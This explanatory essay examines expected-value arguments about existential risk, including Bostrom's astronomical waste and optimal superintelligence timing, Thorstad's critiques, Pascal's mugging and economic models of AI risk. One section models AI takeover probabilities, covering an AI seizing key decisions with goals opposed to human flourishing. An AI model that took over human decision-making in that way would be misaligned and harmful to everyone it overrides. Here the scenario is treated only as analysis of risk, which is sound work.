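A 5 per cent risk of extinction means an expected loss of 415 million lives, counting only the 8.3 billion people now alive. Extinction would also prevent every life that could have come later. Nick Bostrom has argued since 2003 that this further loss is so much larger that it should determine the priorities of anyone trying to do the most good. The expected loss is the probability of extinction multiplied by the number of lives lost or prevented, and that number depends mostly on how long humanity would last if it got through the present danger.

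### Bostrom's argument

*Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) starts by estimating how many possible lives are lost by delaying space settlement. The Virgo Supercluster, a group of galaxies that includes our own, has about 10¹³ stars. If each could support 10 billion people, the supercluster could hold 10²³ people at a time, and each second of delay in settling it would lose more than 10 trillion possible lives. If computers built around the stars ran simulated minds instead, the loss would be about 10³⁸ lives per century of delay.

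Bostrom concluded that safety matters far more than the speed of technological development. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades wastes a tiny part of their potential value, whereas extinction wastes all of it. If the usable period is a billion years, adding one percentage point of extinction risk loses as much expected value as a delay of 10 million years, which is 1 per cent of that period.

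Ten years later, Bostrom, in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), showed that the argument does not need other galaxies. The calculation for Earth alone assumes that:

- lives usually have positive value, and two similar lives are worth twice as much as one;
- a life counts the same whenever it takes place, and whether or not the person exists yet;
- Earth can support a billion people for another billion years;
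- an average life lasts about 100 years;
- humanity, if it avoids catastrophe, lives out the whole billion years.

A billion people for a billion years makes 10¹⁸ years of life, or 10¹⁶ lives. A millionth of one percentage point is 10⁻⁸, so reducing the risk by that much is worth

10⁻⁸ × 10¹⁶ = 10⁸, or 100 million lives.

Bostrom's highest estimate, for simulated minds, is 10⁵² lives. If that estimate has only a 1 per cent chance of being right, cutting existential risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point (10⁻²⁰) has an expected gain of 10⁻²⁰ × 0.01 × 10⁵² = 10³⁰ lives. Bostrom's paper gives 10²⁰, which is 10 billion times too low on its own assumptions. The error does not weaken the conclusion that tiny reductions in risk have enormous expected value, because with stakes this large almost any inputs lead to it.

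Bostrom's rule of thumb for acting on these calculations is "maxipok", which means maximising the probability of an "OK outcome", one that avoids existential catastrophe. He limits it to people acting out of impersonal concern for humanity as a whole, and grants that there are other moral ends. He also distinguishes it from maximin, the rule of choosing the action with the best worst-case outcome. No action can bring existential risk to zero, so the worst case is always existential catastrophe, and following maximin would mean living for the present as if that catastrophe were imminent.

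Someone who accepts Bostrom's view of the stakes can still reject his rule, maxipok. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) describes a hypothetical world government that would eliminate a 1 per cent risk of extinction from terrorism but make the whole future 5 per cent less valuable by entrenching authoritarian control. The expected value of the future would fall from 99 to 95 per cent of its potential, yet the government would be the better choice under maxipok. The rule is reliable only if nearly all possible futures are either very good or close to worthless. The paper gives reasons to doubt this, one being that the people who hold power when AI overtakes human abilities might fix laws and values for a very long time, with results anywhere between those extremes.

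### Thorstad's simple model

Many critics reject one of Bostrom's moral assumptions, such as the assumption that it is a loss when a possible person never comes to exist. The philosopher David Thorstad, one of the sceptics among Carlsmith's reviewers, grants all of these assumptions in *High risk, low reward* (2023) but questions how long humanity will last.

In a model adapted from Toby Ord, every century of human life has the same value v and carries the same risk r of extinction, and nothing has value afterwards. The chance of surviving the next i centuries is (1 − r)ⁱ, so the expected value of the future is

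V = v[(1 − r) + (1 − r)² + (1 − r)³ + …] = v(1 − r)/r.

At a risk of 20 per cent a century, the future is worth four centuries. At 0.1 per cent it is worth 999.

Now suppose someone can remove a fraction f of this century's risk but cannot affect later centuries. If humanity survives this century, it gains that century's value v and still has a future worth V ahead of it. Together these come to v + v(1 − r)/r = v/r. The action raises the chance of survival by fr, so the gain is

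fr × v/r = fv.

The risk r cancels out exactly because a higher risk gives the action more danger to remove but leaves a shorter future to save. Halving a 20 per cent risk and halving a 2 per cent risk are each worth half a century. Removing this century's risk is worth one century, which is large but not astronomical.

If the action removes a fixed number of percentage points instead of a fixed share, high risk makes it less valuable. A reduction of d is worth d × v/r, so cutting the risk by a tenth of a point is worth 0.5v when the risk is 0.2 per cent a century and 0.005v when it is 20 per cent. Bostrom's own example shrinks dramatically. With a billion people, v is a billion lives, and at a constant risk of 20 per cent a reduction of 10⁻⁸ is worth

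10⁻⁸ × 10⁹ / 0.2 = 50 lives, not 100 million.

A constant yearly risk of extinction acts like a discount rate, and the Stern Review used it as one. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) similarly derives discounting from individual mortality and extinction risk in an economic model. In that model, acknowledging the risk of extinction lowers the incentive to prevent it.

Thorstad also tried assumptions more favourable to Bostrom. If a century's value grows in proportion to its distance from now, removing a tenth of this century's risk is worth 0.5v at a 20 per cent risk and 50v at 0.2 per cent. If value grows with the square of the distance, the figures are 4.5v and about 50,000v, so growth adds much more value to risk reduction when the risk is low. Without growth, even an action that cut the risk by a tenth in *every* century would be worth only about 0.56v at 20 per cent. Arguing that humanity is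 in great danger may therefore weaken the case for Bostrom's conclusion, unless the danger will pass.

### Danger in a short period

Defenders of Bostrom's conclusion usually reply that the danger will pass. They argue that humanity has acquired the power to destroy itself before learning to control that power, and that if it survives the next few centuries it will be fairly safe. The astronomer Carl Sagan called this dangerous period the time of perils.

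Suppose the danger lasts N centuries at risk r each, after which the risk falls for good and the remaining future is worth S. Removing a fraction f of this century's risk then gains

fv[1 − (1 − r)ᴺ] + fr(1 − r)ᴺ⁻¹ × S.

The first part is worth at most a century, but the second can be enormous because it is the extra chance of reaching safety multiplied by the value of a safe future. The table shows the value of removing a tenth of this century's risk if the risk during the dangerous period is 20 per cent a century.

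| Risk per century afterwards | 2 dangerous centuries | 5 | 10 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6v | 0.9v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.1% | 16v | 8.3v | 2.8v | 0.1v |
| 0.01% | 160v | 82v | 26.9v | 0.1v |

A higher estimate of present risk can now strengthen the case for action. The factor r(1 − r)ᴺ⁻¹ is largest when the risk per century, r, equals 1/N, where N is the number of centuries the danger lasts. If the danger lasts one century, a higher risk always makes removing a tenth of it more valuable. If it lasts ten, this is true only up to a risk of about 10 per cent a century.

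The reply works, but only if a lot is true. Thorstad (2025), in *Epistemics (Part 10: The nontrivial probability gambit)*, lists the claims behind the highest estimates. The risk must be high now, at perhaps 10 to 20 per cent a century, fall by a factor of 10,000 or more within a few centuries, and then stay low for a million or a billion years without exception.

Thorstad finds the usual reasons for expecting such a fall in risk too weak. One is that humanity will grow wiser and more united. He reckons that unity could make safety at most about twenty times as important to those in charge, because a united world would have about twenty times as many people to protect as a country with 5 per cent of the population. Another is Leopold Aschenbrenner's economic model, in which people spend more on safety as they grow richer and extra consumption matters less to them. Thorstad objects that the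 model treats consumption as the source of danger, whereas most pessimists blame technology. Safety technology can also be dangerous, since a device that deflects asteroids away from Earth could deflect them towards it.

Bostrom gives further reasons in the 2013 paper. Once people live in many self-sustaining space colonies, no disaster on one planet can kill everyone. A mature civilisation would also have fewer dangerous technologies left to discover, and superintelligent advisers to help it foresee trouble.

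AI may provide the best argument that the period of danger will be short, but Thorstad's 2023 paper deliberately leaves it aside. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to him, treats superintelligence as a single trial with three outcomes: people can't build it, they build it and survive, or they build it and don't survive. If they survive and the system is benign, it might also remove the other threats. But a one-off danger from AI does not by itself make the remaining future long. Ord's estimate of a 1 in 6 total risk this century includes about a 1 in 15 chance of catastrophe from causes other than AI. If that 1 in 15 risk recurred every century, the future beyond AI would be worth only 14 centuries. The argument therefore also needs the benign system to keep removing other threats for as long as the estimate of future lives assumes people will survive.

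### Three alleged mistakes

Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, goes through published calculations, starting with Bostrom's 10⁻⁸. A calculation that multiplies this reduction by 10¹⁶ lives is about the *cumulative* risk over the whole billion years, and nobody today controls most of that. If all ten million centuries carried the same risk, even a 10⁻⁸ chance of surviving them would require a risk per century of

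1 − (10⁻⁸)^(1/10,000,000) ≈ 1.8 in a million,

which is about 100,000 times lower than the 20 per cent that many pessimists accept. (Thorstad's paper has 1.6 in a million.) A change that sounds tiny would really be a huge one, repeated by every generation.

Whether Bostrom made a mistake here again depends on whether we live in a time of perils. If later centuries are perfectly safe, cutting this century's risk by 10⁻⁸ cuts the cumulative risk by the same amount. The table gives the value of that cut for different levels of later risk, using Bostrom's population assumptions.

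| Risk in each later century | Expected lives gained by cutting this century's risk by 10⁻⁸ |
|---|---|
| 20% | 50 |
| 0.1% | 10,000 |
| 0.01% | 100,000 |
| 1 in 10 million | 63 million |
| Zero | 100 million |

Bostrom's figure holds only if the risk in later centuries is about 1 in 10 million per century or less. The long survival of *Homo* shows only that the natural risk is below about 1 in 10,000 per century, a limit about 1,000 times higher.

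Another alleged mistake is to ignore background risk, the chance that something else destroys humanity even if one threat is removed. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie estimated the value of spending $250 billion to cut biological risk by 1 per cent of its level. With a population of 10 billion for a million years, 10¹⁶ years of life are at stake. If the biological risk is 2 per cent a century, their method gives 2 trillion extra years of life at 12.5 cents each. Thorstad added a total risk of 20 per cent a century from all causes, and the cost per year of life rose to $50. When he also assumed that the money reduces biological risk only in the present century, the cost rose to $250. His benchmark for the best global health charities is about $100 per year of life.

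Thorstad's remaining objection concerns population. Bostrom uses the number of people Earth *could* support, whereas demographers estimate how many there are likely to be. If fertility settles at 1.66 children per woman, only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever live, according to one projection. Reducing the risk of losing 30 billion lives by 10⁻⁸ would save 300 lives in expectation. Thorstad also revised a model by the philosopher Christian Tarsney in which humanity spreads through space at a tenth of the speed of light. In Tarsney's version, spending on extinction risk has a higher expected value than spending on global health as long as the later risk is below about 1.3 per cent a century. When Thorstad assumed that settlers spend a thousand years on each planet before moving on, the threshold fell to about 0.15 per cent.

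But a projection of births over many centuries is weak evidence, and an expected value has to average over the possibility that it is wrong. If there is a 99 per cent chance of 30 billion future people and a 1 per cent chance of 10¹⁶, the mean is about 10¹⁴, only 100 times smaller than Bostrom's figure, even though the low projection is almost certainly right. Thorstad himself mentions that digital minds might come much closer than humans to filling the available space, because their makers could program them to multiply.

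The philosopher Richard Yetter-Chappell objects to Thorstad's whole approach because showing that the time of perils is unproven, or even improbable, does not show that the expected stakes are low. If someone gives a 1 per cent chance to perfect safety after this century and a 99 per cent chance to a constant 20 per cent risk, Bostrom's reduction is worth 0.01 × 100 million, or a million lives, and Thorstad's scenario adds almost nothing to the total. With these figures, the safe future adds more to the expected value than the dangerous one as long as its probability is above about 1 in 2 million.

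Thorstad answers that a claim with so many parts does not deserve a probability of 1 per cent by default. It is not obvious to him that the probability is near 1 per cent, 10⁻⁵ or even 10⁻¹⁵, and he notes that anyone can invent equally grand claims that point the other way, such as a future in which everyone is tied up and forced to listen to Christmas carols forever. Yetter-Chappell finds the time of perils far more credible than the carols future, and says the 1 per cent only illustrated how expected value works. Yetter-Chappell's arithmetic is correct, but Thorstad is right that it leaves open what probability a very long and safe future deserves.

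### Pascal's mugging

An expected value calculation that depends on a tiny probability of a vast reward can also justify absurd choices. Decision theorists call this problem Pascal's mugging, after Pascal's wager that belief in God is worth the small cost because the possible reward is infinite. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) credits the finite version to Eliezer Yudkowsky in 2007 and Bostrom in 2009. Russell (2022) retells the story in *Planning for Pascal's Mugging*. A stranger in a dark alley claims magical powers and offers Pascal 1,000 quadrillion days of happy life in exchange for his wallet. If Pascal thinks there is one chance in a quadrillion that the stranger is telling the truth, the expected gain is 1,000 happy days, so he hands over the wallet. The stranger could have offered even more days if Pascal had hesitated.

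Most people would keep the wallet, but it is hard to find a sensible rule that supports this choice. In an example from *Expected Value Fanaticism*, a donor prefers a 1 per cent chance of saving 1,000 people to the certainty of saving one, and few people object to this ordinary use of expected value. But if it is always worth accepting a chance 1 per cent smaller than the last for a large enough increase in the prize, then after about 2,750 such trades a certainty has become a chance of one in a trillion. If each trade is an improvement, the final gamble should be better than the original certainty.

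In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas call a theory reckless if it accepts the final gamble. Such a theory would have a person give up 100 more years of life, and almost certainly die at once, for a one-in-a-trillion chance of living for some vast but finite time. A theory is timid if at some point it refuses to accept even a slightly lower probability, however large the finite prize. Timid theories avoid the mugging but have other strange results. According to a Global Priorities Institute summary of the paper, a timid theory's choice between two rescues can depend on whether a stranger in a distant galaxy has also decided to attempt a rescue.

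Some philosophers accept a form of timidity that ignores probabilities below a cut-off. Thorstad lists proposed cut-offs of about 10⁻⁵ from the Marquis de Condorcet, 10⁻⁶ from the mathematician Émile Borel and 5 × 10⁻¹⁶ from the philosopher Bradley Monton. *Exceeding Expectations* (2018) arrives at a cut-off less arbitrarily. Its rule requires people to choose an option only if, for every level of value, that option gives at least as good a chance as any alternative of reaching that level. Because people are unsure how much value the rest of the universe contains, the rule still requires them to take some long shots, down to a probability of about one in a billion. Below that, they may generally refuse.

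Another option is to put an upper limit on value, so that a future 10⁴⁰ times larger is not 10⁴⁰ times better. *Beyond Existential Risk* supports this with the example of a future in which 100 billion people live free and happy lives at any one time. Hardly anyone would trade that future for a 99.9 per cent chance of painless extinction and a 0.1 per cent chance of something even better. An upper limit would defeat the mugger's argument, but it would also prevent Bostrom's 10⁵² lives from counting in full.

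### The optimizer's curse

Pascal's friend in Russell's dialogue suggests instead that Pascal allow for mistakes in his own estimates of expected value. Even if such estimates are right on average, the mistakes do not cancel out when people choose the option with the highest estimate, a problem known as the optimizer's curse.

Suppose three safety projects would each save 100 lives. For each one, an analyst is equally likely to estimate 50 or 150, independently of the others, so no estimate is biased. A funder picks the project with the highest estimate. That estimate is 150 unless all three are 50, which happens one time in eight, so on average the winning estimate is

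(7/8 × 150) + (1/8 × 50) = 137.5 lives.

The project still saves 100. With ten projects, the highest estimate averages 149.9. The overestimate grows with the number of options and the size of the errors, and both are large when people compare many proposals for lowering extinction risk by tiny amounts.

The remedy is to shrink each estimate towards what was plausible beforehand. Suppose that one proposal in 1,000 cuts extinction risk by 10⁻⁸ and the rest do nothing. Analysts recognise every proposal that works, but also credit 5 per cent of the useless ones with the same effect. Of 100,000 proposals, 100 work and 4,995 only appear to. A proposal that analysts credit therefore has about a 2 per cent chance of working, so its expected reduction is about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰, a fiftieth of the estimate. Multiplying by 10¹⁶ lives scales the estimate and the true expected reduction equally, so the result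 is still about fifty times too high.

### Large risks and small changes

People routinely guard against dangers much less likely than a 5 or 10 per cent chance of AI catastrophe. The philosophers Hilary Greaves and Will MacAskill, whom Thorstad quotes, point out that people wear a seat belt for a 500-mile drive, although the risk of dying on it is about one in a million. A person who believes the risk of AI catastrophe is 5 per cent is not in Pascal's position, because 5 per cent is not a tiny probability. The estimate could be badly wrong, but even a value ten times lower would be far above every proposed cut-off for ignoring small probabilities.

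A decision, however, should depend on how much an action changes the probability of catastrophe. A treaty that cut the risk from 10 to 9 per cent would change it by one in a hundred, which is too large for the Pascal's mugging objection to apply. The change from a single donation is far smaller. Greaves and MacAskill suggest, as a lower bound, a 1 in 100,000 chance that $1 billion of well-targeted spending would avert an existential catastrophe from AI. If that chance is spread evenly across the money, a $1,000 donation has a 10⁻¹¹ chance of averting one. This is below Condorcet's and Borel's cut-offs and the one-in-a-billion figure in *Exceeding Expectations*, but well above Monton's cut-off.

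Greaves and MacAskill reply that society as a whole can change the odds by much more than one donor can. This is a good answer for governments and large funders, and a partial one for donors who see themselves as contributing to a joint effort, but it does not settle whether that effort is worth its cost. If 10¹⁶ lives are at stake, spending $1 billion saves 10¹¹ lives in expectation at their lower bound for risk reduction, or one cent per life. With the same billion people per century but a constant 20 per cent risk, it saves 50,000 lives at $20,000 each, four times the $5,000 that Thorstad cites for saving a life with malaria nets.

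Small changes in risk are also harder to estimate than large risks, and even their direction may be unclear. A safety technique might prevent a disaster, or it might reassure a company into releasing a system it would otherwise have held back. If a $1,000 donation has a 55 per cent chance of lowering the risk by 10⁻¹¹ and a 45 per cent chance of raising it by as much, the expected reduction is 10⁻¹². If the chances are reversed, the donation does harm in expectation, and the expected harm grows with the number of future lives. An adviser could be sure that the risk of AI catastrophe is 10 per cent and still not know which set of chances is right.

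## Expected value for people alive today

If the calculation counts only the 8.3 billion people now alive, the result depends on how much people would pay for a small cut in their own risk of death and what they would gain if advanced AI went well. Disputes over how long humanity will last no longer affect it.

### What a 1 per cent risk is worth

US government agencies compare safety measures using the value of a statistical life, which is about $10 million. Economists infer it from choices such as the extra pay people want for dangerous work, so it is not the price of any particular person's life. If workers ask for an extra $1,000 a year to accept an additional 1-in-10,000 annual chance of death, 10,000 of them together receive $10 million for one expected death.

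On this measure, avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth 0.01 × $10 million = $100,000 per person, more than the United States produces per person in a year. About three quarters of the researchers in AI Impacts' 2024 survey put the risk of extinction or similar disempowerment from AI at 1 per cent or more.

The $100,000 is extrapolated from a value of a statistical life estimated from much smaller risks. Few people could pay $5 million to avoid a 50 per cent risk, and most would pay less per unit of risk if the payment took a large share of their wealth. But the value of a statistical life covers only a person's own death, and extinction would also kill everyone that person cares about.

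A government can apply the same $10 million per life to its whole population. With 340 million Americans, cutting the risk of extinction by a tenth of a percentage point saves 340,000 lives in expectation, worth $3.4 trillion. A programme that costs $100 billion pays for itself if it lowers the risk by 0.003 percentage points. Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley argued along these lines in 2024 that ordinary cost-benefit analysis justifies far more spending against catastrophes than governments now undertake, even if it gives no weight to future generations. The method also limits spending in a way that counting Bostrom's 10¹⁶ future lives would not, because a government stops spending when the next life saved costs more than $10 million.

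The value of removing a risk is not the amount to spend on it, a question that the economist Charles Jones took up in a 2025 paper. The answer depends on what the money buys. Suppose that spending s dollars per person multiplies a 1 per cent risk by e^(−s/k), so that k dollars remove 63 per cent of it. Spending should continue until the last dollar buys exactly a dollar's worth of safety, which happens at

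s = k × ln($100,000 / k).

The best spending is about $4,600 per person if k is $1,000 and about $23,000 if k is $10,000. If k is $100,000 or more, the best spending is zero, because even the first dollar buys no more than a dollar's worth of safety. The ideal budget therefore rises and then falls as safety becomes more expensive. Nobody has a good estimate of k for AI.

### Growth against extinction

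These calculations count only the dangers of AI. Jones had included the benefits as well in a 2024 paper on economic growth and existential risk. In Jones's model, as summarised in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026), a planner decides how long to run an AI system that speeds up growth but carries the same chance of extinction every year.

A simplified version shows the trade-off. Let v be the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Ten million dollars spread over 40 remaining years is $250,000 a year, so for someone who consumes $50,000 a year, v is 5. Another year of AI raises consumption by a fraction g and brings a chance δ of losing everything. The planner should carry on as long as

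g > δ × v.

If AI adds 10 per cent a year to consumption and the extinction risk is 1 per cent a year, the planner should stop when v reaches 10. The value of v rises over time because richer people gain less from extra consumption and have more to lose by dying. How fast it rises depends on relative risk aversion, θ. At θ = 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, while at θ = 2 each doubling adds half as much as the one before.

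| | Years of AI | Total extinction risk | Final consumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| θ = 1 | 50 | 39% | 148 times today's |
| θ = 2 | 6 | 6% | 1.8 times today's |

If the risk is 2 per cent a year, the planner should not start, whichever value of θ is right. Jones also found that the best running time depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses its value.

He also found that the planner accepts much more total risk if AI lowers death rates, because extra years of life do not lose value as extra consumption does. If success doubled people's remaining lives from 40 years to 80 and left consumption unchanged, launching the AI would raise life expectancy at any extinction risk below 50 per cent.

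### Growiec and Prettner's scenarios

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, use a similar planner but allow for extinction that comes long after AI has taken charge. Their model concerns transformative AI, which does every economically valuable task better than people. Catastrophe depends on four probabilities:

- p₁, that transformative AI arrives within the period considered;
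- p₂, that it then takes over the most important decisions;
- p₃, that its goals conflict with human flourishing from the start;
- p₄, that its goals are right at first but it can't correct them when circumstances change.

The total is

p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄.

Growiec and Prettner know of no expert estimates for these four probabilities. They chose values that reproduce the overall estimates of well-known people, and warn readers not to attribute the values to those people. These examples are still useful because they show how little readers can learn from an overall estimate alone.

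| Illustration | p₁ | p₂ | p₃ | p₄ | Doom | Aligned AI in charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every step a coin toss | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 19% | 6% |
| AI arrives, people probably keep control | 100% | 30% | 30% | 50% | 20% | 11% |
| AI takes over, probably with good goals | 100% | 80% | 10% | 10% | 15% | 65% |

The totals are close, but the chance of the best outcome varies by a factor of ten, so someone deciding whether to build the technology needs both columns.

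In the main case, consumption grows by 1.75 per cent a year without an AI takeover and by 30 per cent a year after a successful one. The planner discounts the future at 3 per cent a year, so benefits more than a century away make up only about 5 per cent of the value of a steady stream, and future generations count only a little. The table gives the largest risk of immediate extinction that the planner would accept and, separately, the earliest date at which the planner would accept *certain* extinction in return for the growth before it.

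| θ | Largest immediate risk | Earliest certain extinction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | anything short of certainty | 20 years |
| 1 | 45% | 42 years |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | 196 years |
| 2 | 0.001% | 379 years |

(One sentence of the paper misprints the 0.28 per cent as 0.0028.) The sharp change above θ = 1 occurs because well-being then has a ceiling, and people already close to it have little to gain. At θ = 1 or below, well-being can grow without limit, so a rich enough future outweighs almost any risk. Growiec and Prettner prefer a θ of 1.5, in line with most estimates from individual behaviour. They note that the people who decide whether to deploy AI may be far less cautious.

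Growiec and Prettner also ask how much the planner would pay for safety if AI development cannot be stopped. Even at θ = 1, the planner would give up 87.5 per cent of consumption every year to remove a 10 per cent chance of immediate extinction. If p₃ and p₄ are each 1 per cent and the later extinction comes after 50 years, the planner would still give up about 25 per cent in the main case. They compare these figures with the roughly $50 million spent on reducing catastrophic AI risk in 2020 and conclude that the underinvestment is colossal.

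Giving up 87.5 per cent of consumption is less of a sacrifice than it sounds. If consumption grows by 30 per cent a year, the loss puts someone only about seven years behind. With ordinary growth, making up the same loss would take more than a century. The figure is also the most the planner would give up for complete safety, and no available measure would provide that.

### Bostrom's break-even risk

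Nick Bostrom's 2013 argument for preventing extinction was based on the value of future lives, but his 2026 paper considers only the interests of people who already exist. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal condition, and rejects the more common comparison with Russian roulette because about 170,000 people already die each day.

In the simplest version, people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence. If it goes well, medicine keeps everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07 per cent, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If it goes badly, everyone dies at once. With a catastrophe risk of x, launching raises life expectancy if

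(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any x below about 97 per cent. The result depends on the size of the benefit, as the table shows. Bostrom gives the first two figures, and the others follow from his formulas.

| If the launch succeeds | Break-even risk |
|---|---|
| People live another 1,400 years | 97% |
| People live another 60 years | 33% |
| 1,400 years, discounted at 3% a year | 44% |
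| The same, and life is twice as good | 72% |
| The same, and extra years gradually lose value | 61% |

Discounting more than halves the 97 per cent because most of the 1,400 years then hardly count. The last row accounts for risk aversion, since few people would stake their lives on a coin toss to double their remaining years. Bostrom models this with the kind of curve economists use for consumption, but with a parameter value of 0.26, taken from health economics. This value measures something different from the one used for consumption, because someone could get little from owning another house and still want to live many more years.

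### The best launch date

A break-even risk only settles whether launching now is better than never launching. Waiting may be better than both, because safety research can lower the risk in the meantime. In Bostrom's model, people die at a rate m₀ = 1/40 a year before the launch and m₁ = 1/1,400 after it, and the catastrophe risk shrinks at a rate r. Waiting costs the lives of those who die before the launch, and the best moment comes when the risk has fallen to

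(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r).

If safety research removes 10 per cent of the remaining risk each year, r is 0.105 and the best launch risk is 18.6 per cent, whatever the initial risk. Risk takes 9.4 years to fall to that level from 50 per cent. If research removes half of the remaining risk each year, the best launch risk is 3.4 per cent and the wait from 50 per cent is 3.9 years. If research removes 1 per cent a year, the best launch risk is about 69 per cent, so a world that starts at 50 per cent should launch immediately. Waits are longest when initial risk is high and progress is slow but useful.

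The next table shows how the other assumptions change the wait, with research removing 10 per cent of the risk each year.

| Assumptions | Starting risk 20% | 50% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| All years count equally | 8 months | 9.4 years | 15.5 years |
| 3% discount rate | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 17.4 years |
| The same, and life after success is twice as good | none | 6.7 years | 12.8 years |
| The same, and extra years gradually lose value | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 14.1 years |

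Discounting lengthens the wait before launch because it shrinks the distant benefits but not the danger of dying at launch. A better life after success shortens the wait. In the last row, the risk at launch is still 18 to 22 per cent.

The best launch date also depends on how long a person has left to live. With the first row's assumptions and a starting risk of 50 per cent, someone with 10 years left should want a launch in about four months, and someone with 60 years left should want to wait nearly 13 years. Bostrom argues that giving extra weight to the worst-off therefore favours an earlier date, since the old, the sick and the poor have less to lose and less time. The opposite follows if a life is essentially complete at about 70, because the young then have the most at stake. Bostrom rejects that view, partly because of a study in which more than two thirds of hospital patients aged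 80 and over would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health.

In a more detailed model, safety research speeds up once AGI exists, because researchers can then study the real system. Bostrom assumes they cut the risk at a rate of 70 per cent a year for about four months and 25 per cent a year for the following year, after which progress slows. Those 16 months remove nearly half the risk. If AGI is five years away and research removes 5 per cent of the risk a year until then, the best pause is nine months for a starting risk of 20 per cent, 1.3 years for 50 per cent and 5 years for 95 per cent. If developers can also speed up the first stage, the best plan at a starting risk of 20 per cent is to skip the five years entirely and then pause for 1.3 years.

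Bostrom condenses this advice into "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The advice to pause briefly depends largely on the assumed burst of safety progress, which nobody has measured. Safety tests would improve the decision by allowing an early launch if a system keeps passing and a later one if it keeps failing. Bostrom adds that a badly run pause could do harm, for instance by driving the work into secret military programmes or becoming a permanent ban. He says the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

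### Objections and replies

Readers of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on the forum LessWrong objected that the 1,400-year life expectancy looked arbitrary and that a million years would have made almost any risk acceptable. Bostrom agreed that he had picked the number somewhat arbitrarily, to show that life expectancy can rise even at high levels of AI risk. He replied that in the fuller models an immediate launch is not always best, even if people could live for a billion years. Calculations with a 3 per cent discount rate support this, since going from 1,400 years to a billion raises the break-even risk only from 44 to 45 per cent.

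The figure also assumes that everyone gets the treatment, which another reader doubted. If only a tenth of survivors lived for 1,400 years and the rest kept their 40, the average would be 176 years and the break-even risk 77 per cent. If only one in a hundred did, the break-even risk would be 25 per cent. Bostrom's discussion of fairness covers the timing of a launch but not who would benefit from it.

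Several critics pointed out that superintelligence may not be the only way to live longer. One observed that the paper tests what would happen if death rates fell for other reasons, but never estimates how likely that is. Another argued that the case for gambling on AI applies better to cryonics, which does not endanger anyone else. Bostrom accepted that progress in either field would make it worth waiting longer for superintelligence. But he said that hardly anyone signs up for cryonics and that anti-ageing research has been slow, though AI short of superintelligence might speed it up. He gave no probability, so a reader who thinks effective anti-ageing medicine is likely within 30 years cannot rely on the published delays as they stand.

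The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that the paper does not mention consent. He thinks a solid majority of the world's population should approve before anyone takes such a step, though unanimous agreement would be too much to ask. He also doubts that people want what the model assumes, and expects that most would reject even a 1 per cent chance of an AI apocalypse in 2030 in return for living to 1,000.

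The researcher Jan Kulveit made a similar complaint on the forum, saying that the surgery comparison ignores the patient's own wishes. Bostrom replied that a patient makes the final decision but may still want an analysis of the trade-offs, which is the same whoever ought to decide. His reply defends the calculation, but the comparison is still misleading because surgery risks only the patient's life, while a launch would risk everyone's.

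The sharpest criticism concerned people not yet born. A commenter argued that the same reasoning would have told every earlier generation to gamble humanity's survival on a slim hope of immortality. Bostrom replied that he was exploring the implications of the narrow view, which he accepts only as part of a more complex ethics. He added that governments come closer to serving their current citizens than to weighing all possible future people equally. The commenter answered that caring less about future people is very different from being indifferent to extinction. Häggström also finds Bostrom's disclaimer inadequate and holds him responsible for publishing this half of the analysis first.

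One reader calculated how a little concern for later generations would change the best launch date. If the starting risk is 20 per cent and research removes 10 per cent of it a year, people who care only about themselves would do best to launch after eight months, with a life expectancy of about 1,120 years. People willing to give up a tenth of that for later generations would wait 11 years and still expect about 1,000 years of life, and the extinction risk at launch would fall from 18.6 to about 6 per cent.

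### The inputs that move the answers most

The results of Jones's model and of Growiec and Prettner's depend mostly on θ, but Growiec and Prettner's also depend on the level of consumption at which they assume life is worth nothing. Their tables imply that today's consumption is about 47,000 times that level, apparently because they measure annual consumption in dollars and set that level at one dollar. At θ = 1.5, this makes a year of life worth about 430 years of consumption, or $20 million. The $10 million value of a statistical life implies that a year of life is worth about five years of consumption.

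The next table keeps their growth and discount rates but sets the value of a year of life at five years of consumption.

| θ | Largest acceptable risk, as published | With a year of life worth 5 years of consumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 63% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | 18% |
| 2 | 0.001% | 9% |

At their preferred θ, the acceptable risk is now about 65 times higher. A planner who used Toby Ord's estimate of 10 per cent would refuse the gamble under the published figures but take it under the revised ones. The planner would still refuse at 25 per cent, the median estimate among the AI safety leaders surveyed in 2026.

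Bostrom's simplest calculation depends most on how much extra life people get and whether they discount it. His launch dates are also very sensitive to the death rate during the wait. A constant rate of 1/40 a year gives the right average remaining lifespan, but it means that 2.5 per cent of the people now alive, over 200 million, die in the first year of delay. He cites 170,000 deaths a day, which is 62 million a year, or 0.75 per cent. This rate is lower because most people are young and deaths cluster in old age.

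With a death rate of 0.75 per cent and research that removes 10 per cent of the risk each year, his formula gives 6 per cent as the risk at which it is best to launch, down from 18.6 per cent. The best delay rises from 8 months to 11 years if the starting risk is 20 per cent, and from 9 years to 20 years if it is 50 per cent. The death rate of people now alive will rise as they age, so the best delays lie somewhere between the two sets of figures.
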